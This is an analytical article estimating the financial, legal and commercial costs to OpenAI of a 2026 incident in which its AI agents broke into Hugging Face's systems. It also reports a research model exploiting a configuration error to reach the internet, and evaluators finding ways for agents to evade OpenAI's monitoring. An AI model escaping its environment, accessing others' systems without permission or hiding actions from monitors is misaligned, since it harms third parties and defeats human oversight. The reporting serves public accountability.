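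4 million dollars ÷ 3 million hours ≈ 1.33 dollars an hour for older chips

15 million dollars ÷ 3 million hours = 5 dollars an hour for newer ones

Forlini thought 7 million dollars was a safe estimate of the investigation's cost. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was 10 billion dollars, or about 4.5 million an hour, so it took in that much in roughly an hour and a half. Even 15 million would be little more than three hours of revenue.

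The true cost could be lower or higher than the experts' estimate. It could be lower because, as Forlini cautioned, OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget. In that case the company spent no extra money, although it gave up whatever research those chips would have done. It could be higher because a company short of computing power also gives up sales. The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had a margin of about 70% on the computing it sold, so a customer would pay about 3.3 times what the same computing cost OpenAI. At that price, computing that cost 7 million dollars would have sold for

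7 million dollars ÷ 0.3 ≈ 23 million dollars

The estimate also stops in early August, less than three weeks after OpenAI first noticed the activity. The company published a technical report later that month and was still reviewing its agents' behaviour in October. The estimate leaves out the staff and outside firms, such as the security company CrowdStrike, that worked on the case. The whole investigation may well have cost several times as much as the computing in its first weeks, though that would still be less than a day of OpenAI's revenue.

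### Two pauses in training

The lost research time probably cost OpenAI more than the investigation did. At the August conference, an OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security."

OpenAI gave the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the break-in, the company had stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a sum.

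A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI announced by 26 September that it was pausing training of its most capable models, and Reuters reported that training resumed on 1 October. Meanwhile, OpenAI barred internet access during training and had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments so that it could fix the flaws they found.

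A rough upper limit for the cost of the August pause comes from assuming that it set back all of OpenAI's growth by two weeks. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported a rise of nearly 50%, apparently on the previous quarter, which implies about 6.7 billion dollars before and an increase of 3.3 billion. A quarter has thirteen weeks, so a two-week delay would reduce a later quarter's revenue by about

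3.3 billion dollars × 2/13 ≈ 500 million dollars

The actual loss was surely much smaller, because only part of OpenAI's training stopped, work on products for customers continued, and the company could use the idle chips for something else. But if the pause caused even a tenth of that delay, it cost about 50 million dollars, several times the estimate for the investigation.

The new monitoring of its models' behaviour is a continuing expense for OpenAI, which estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the cost of the monitored computing. At that rate, monitoring $35 million of computing would cost $7 million, as much as the first weeks of the investigation. OpenAI very likely monitors far more computing than that every year.

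It is less clear how much of this the break-in caused. Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, quotes the company as telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI also had another reason to stop, because in early August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might be dangerously good at hacking. Its written policy committed it to pause development at that point.

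OpenAI had an interest in this explanation, because slowing down out of caution looks better than stopping because it lost control. The break-in clearly caused the first stoppage, which came immediately afterwards and before the finding about Astra. The break-in and the finding probably both contributed to the two-week pause. The September pause followed a separate, smaller lapse.

### Hugging Face's demand for 100 million dollars of computing

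The July break-in had an identifiable victim in Hugging Face, unlike Microsoft's exposure of its researchers' files. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

The demand was worth about 22 hours of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. Meeting it would have cost OpenAI less than that, because computing that an ordinary customer would buy for 100 million dollars would cost the company about 30 million at a 70% margin. If OpenAI had paid, the payment would have been the clearest measurable cost of the break-in, with a named recipient, a sum and a stated reason.

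Delangue did not sue OpenAI. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* described his aim as "radical transparency", and he had said on the day of OpenAI's admission that he believed there was no malicious intent. Hugging Face also had business reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it depends on AI developers using its site. OpenAI gave it special access to models without the usual safety filters. Such filters had stopped Hugging Face's security team from using leading commercial models to analyze the attack, so the team had used an open-weight model on its own computers, which gave OpenAI's open-weight competitors a little publicity.

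### State investigations, the Senate and a lawsuit

Regulators responded faster and in greater numbers than after any of OpenAI's earlier lapses in the United States:

- Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls had violated state consumer-protection law, as Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, reported.
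- By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the break-in, according to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.
- In early September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and asked for internal communications by 1 October, as Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, described.

Hawley, who co-signed the 2023 letter to Meta about LLaMA, chairs the subcommittee conducting the inquiry. He accused OpenAI of withholding important details from its technical report. Besides the break-in, the inquiry covers what he called growing allegations that new AI products threaten human existence.

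None of these steps was itself a penalty. A subpoena and an order to keep records add legal fees and limit what a company can safely delete, but they matter mainly because they may lead to something larger.

Criminal law is an awkward fit for the case because the main US anti-hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended the agents to do so, and Delangue's remark about intent makes that harder to prove. The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

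Civil law may suit the case better. On 29 September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The group relied on a California law that bars companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm on its own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

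The group asked for a court order against further unauthorized access. It sought no damages, partly because it relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs obtain orders and the return of lost money, but not damages. The state's anti-hacking law allows compensation, but to the owner of the computer, which in this case would be Hugging Face.

A court order, like a Federal Trade Commission order, would cost OpenAI little at first, but a later break-in could put the company in contempt of court. The non-profit may not get such an order, because it has to show that the break-in cost it money. It argues that it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the break-in, but a court could easily find that loss too indirect.

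### OpenAI's revenue before and after

Customers' first reaction to OpenAI's admission would most likely show up in its third-quarter revenue, because 72 of the quarter's 92 days fell on or after the day of the admission. That revenue grew by nearly half. The Information reported that growth had been slower before and recovered as demand picked up for OpenAI's newer models and business products. Some customers may still have left or delayed signing, but not enough to stop revenue growth from accelerating.

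The fourth quarter looks worse. OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of 50 billion dollars, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026) added that this was nearly 20% below the company's own outlook. If the gap were exactly 20%, OpenAI had expected

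50 billion dollars ÷ 0.8 = 62.5 billion dollars

and was missing 12.5 billion dollars of annualized revenue, or about a billion dollars a month.

The internal target is only a rough estimate of the revenue OpenAI would have had without the lapses. Companies often set ambitious targets to motivate their staff, and if OpenAI set this one after July, it may already have allowed for some damage from the break-in.

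The timing could suggest that the lapses hurt sales, since growth stopped just after the September news about leaked images, government websites and a second pause. The leaked images involved ChatGPT's own users, whereas the Hugging Face break-in had not affected customers' data.

According to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), the people who described the shortfall to the Journal instead blamed the weak launch of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, and said that neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as the company expected. Anthropic had also pulled ahead in coding and workplace tools. These explanations are more convincing than the break-ins, because a customer who left OpenAI over rogue agents would have had trouble finding a leading supplier without the same problem. Anthropic and Meta had also reported incidents.

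The pauses might still have contributed to the shortfall indirectly, by delaying or weakening the models OpenAI had to sell, though no one quoted in these reports made that connection. This could be the largest cost of the break-ins, but it has the weakest evidence. If the lapses accounted for only 5% of the shortfall, directly or indirectly, they were costing OpenAI about 50 million dollars a month by the end of November.

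The break-in may also have helped OpenAI commercially, because it showed publicly that the company's models could find and exploit flaws in real systems. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Journal that the company was opening up significant new business in fields such as cybersecurity, and it was preparing models for that market. It is hard to say whether the break-in attracted more buyers than it scared away.

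### Reactions from staff and outside experts

The public criticism began with OpenAI's reluctance to explain itself. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder, called for a much fuller account. OpenAI promised one on 24 July and delivered it about a month later. OpenAI's presentation in early August won some praise for candour, although many viewers found the details more unsettling than they had expected.

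The clearest reaction by an employee came at a different company, Anthropic, where Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned in early September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." Unlike most of the earlier departures, his resignation has a date and a published reason, but that reason was the danger of advanced AI in general. Kapko does not report that Coxon blamed the break-in for his decision, though it may have strengthened his view.

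Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but did not announce that he was leaving. On 24 November, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about how safe their companies' strongest models were. Even serious worries like these need not cost an employer anything, but they could if they led staff to leave or made recruitment harder. A company would probably notice the effect on recruitment long before outsiders could.

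### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, after its spring leaks, its three agent incidents and the wider investigation had all become public. The prospectus seems an ideal source on how such lapses affect a company that sells itself on safety, because Anthropic had to describe its business and risks in it under threat of legal liability.

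That threat also makes its warnings a poor measure of harm. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a listing can sue if the prospectus misstated or left out an important fact, and reasonable care is no defense for the company. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to mention anything that might go wrong. Technology companies routinely warn in their listings that security incidents could damage their reputation, even if they have never had a serious incident. A company that describes trust in its safety as important to its sales is likewise identifying something it could lose, without estimating how much it has already lost.

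Companies also mention past incidents as a legal precaution. In 2018, Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' personal data. It kept quiet for months, while its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has come true can mislead investors. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. After that case, a careful company will probably disclose even a minor lapse, so a mention in a prospectus shows very little about how serious the lapse was.

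The accounts in a prospectus are better evidence of commercial damage than its warnings about reputation, because they could show money set aside for legal claims, the loss of a major customer or an unexplained drop in quarterly revenue. Even then, a slowdown at Anthropic in the second or third quarter would have several possible causes. Almost all the consequences of the spring leaks would fall in the second quarter, which also included the release of Fable 5 and the government order that forced Anthropic to withdraw it. The agent incidents became public in the third quarter, when Fable 5 had just returned to the market.

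Other figures make a collapse very unlikely. The Journal reported in December that OpenAI's revenue was lower than Anthropic's, which suggests that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed 50 billion dollars, up from 47 billion in May. That figure is a minimum, and Anthropic may have grown much faster.

### What investors paid

Anthropic is now a listed company. On 18 November it sold its shares at 83 dollars each, above the expected range, at a valuation of 1.5 trillion dollars, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* put the amount raised at 81.3 billion dollars, the most in any listing. Even if the valuation includes all of that money, the company's value had risen since May by a factor of

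(1,500 − 81.3) ÷ 965 = 1.47

or 47% in about six months. Trading began the next day, and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported a close of just over 97 dollars on a day when US share indexes hit their lowest level in seven months.

Investors knew about the lapses and still wanted more shares at 83 dollars than Anthropic was selling. That rules out a large penalty but not a modest one. If the lapses had reduced the value of the company by 1.3%, the average loss after data breaches in the study by Maréchal and colleagues, the price would have been lower by

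83 dollars × 0.013 ≈ 1.08 dollars

or about 20 billion dollars for the whole company. The banks that arranged the sale misjudged demand by about 14 dollars a share, so nobody could find a missing dollar in the result. Nor is the first-day rise a sign of unusual confidence in Anthropic's security. New listings in the United States have on average gained a little under 20% on their first day since 1980.

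Anthropic's new daily share price will make a future lapse somewhat easier to study, but the size of the company will be an obstacle, as it is with Microsoft. At 97 dollars a share Anthropic was worth about 1.75 trillion dollars. If its unexplained daily movements are about 3%, a plausible figure for a young technology company, the ordinary noise is

1.75 trillion dollars × 0.03 ≈ 53 billion dollars

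and a one-day loss would have to exceed about 105 billion dollars to stand out.

In August, OpenAI was preparing for its own listing, and Forlini expected its handling of the break-in to affect the share price. In early December it was still raising money privately. Its most recent funding valued it at $1.25 trillion, after it lowered both its fundraising target and its target valuation.

OpenAI had to lower its price after a series of embarrassing lapses, but the Journal pointed to its finances as the reason. OpenAI was losing much more money than Anthropic on smaller sales, and it had reportedly committed to spending about 750 billion dollars on computing by the end of the decade. Investors would have had reason to offer less even if no agent had ever left its test environment. They may also have deducted something for the break-ins. At this valuation, a 1% deduction would be 12.5 billion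 dollars, far more than every other cost of the July incident for which there is a figure.

### Imposed and self-chosen costs

Most of OpenAI's known spending on the break-ins was self-chosen, meaning that the company could have declined to pay it, at least for the time being. Outsiders decide on imposed costs, such as a fine, a cancelled contract or the June order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5.

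| Cost to OpenAI | Size | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the investigation, to early August | 4 to 15 million dollars | OpenAI |
| Training pause in August | two weeks; no sum published | OpenAI |
| Training pause in September | at least five days; no sum published | OpenAI |
| Extra monitoring | about 20% of the computing monitored | OpenAI |
| Payment to Hugging Face | 100 million dollars of computing requested, not agreed by 27 July | OpenAI, unless a court orders it |
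| Responding to subpoenas and Senate requests | lawyers' and staff time; no sum published | State and federal officials |
| Non-profit's lawsuit | lawyers' fees; no damages sought | The plaintiff |
| Revenue below target in November | up to 12.5 billion dollars a year, mostly or wholly for other reasons | Customers |

These consequences may show that AI companies have finally begun to be held accountable for losing control. OpenAI held back its largest training run while racing Anthropic, the first time it had done so over safety. After the 2023 forum breach, it told neither the public nor the police. The change makes sense if the company feared something worse than a delay. By the time it announced the August pause, it could not safely ignore Alabama's attorney general and 15 other attorneys general or their offices, and it wanted to sell shares to the public.

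Simple arithmetic shows how strong that last motive could be. Suppose the August pause cost OpenAI the full 500 million dollars of the upper estimate. Compared with a valuation of 1.25 trillion dollars, that is

0.5 billion ÷ 1,250 billion = 0.04%

If the pause raised what investors would pay for the company by even 0.04%, it paid for itself. The prospect of a lower share price is enough to make a company accept such a cost without anyone imposing it.

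The other reading is that OpenAI largely chose costs that suited it. It decided which work to stop and when to restart. In any case, it needed to know how its agents had escaped, because agents that can attack Hugging Face can also attack OpenAI's own systems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the pause as a step towards agreements between companies and countries to slow AI development. Such agreements would also bind OpenAI's competitors. A company can also use a pause of a few weeks to argue that it does not need outside supervision.

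The order of events partly supports each view. OpenAI first stopped its models from running in research systems immediately after the break-in, before the attorneys general wrote, which suggests an engineering decision. Its September pause followed a much smaller incident that it said it had contained, so the company seems to have become stricter with itself. But it had also just been heavily criticized for the other cases that month, and a pause was an obvious way to respond.

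Outsiders have little power to keep such measures in place. Two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several ways for agents to get around it, including one that could have hidden hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The groups had not checked the fixes when they published their findings in October.
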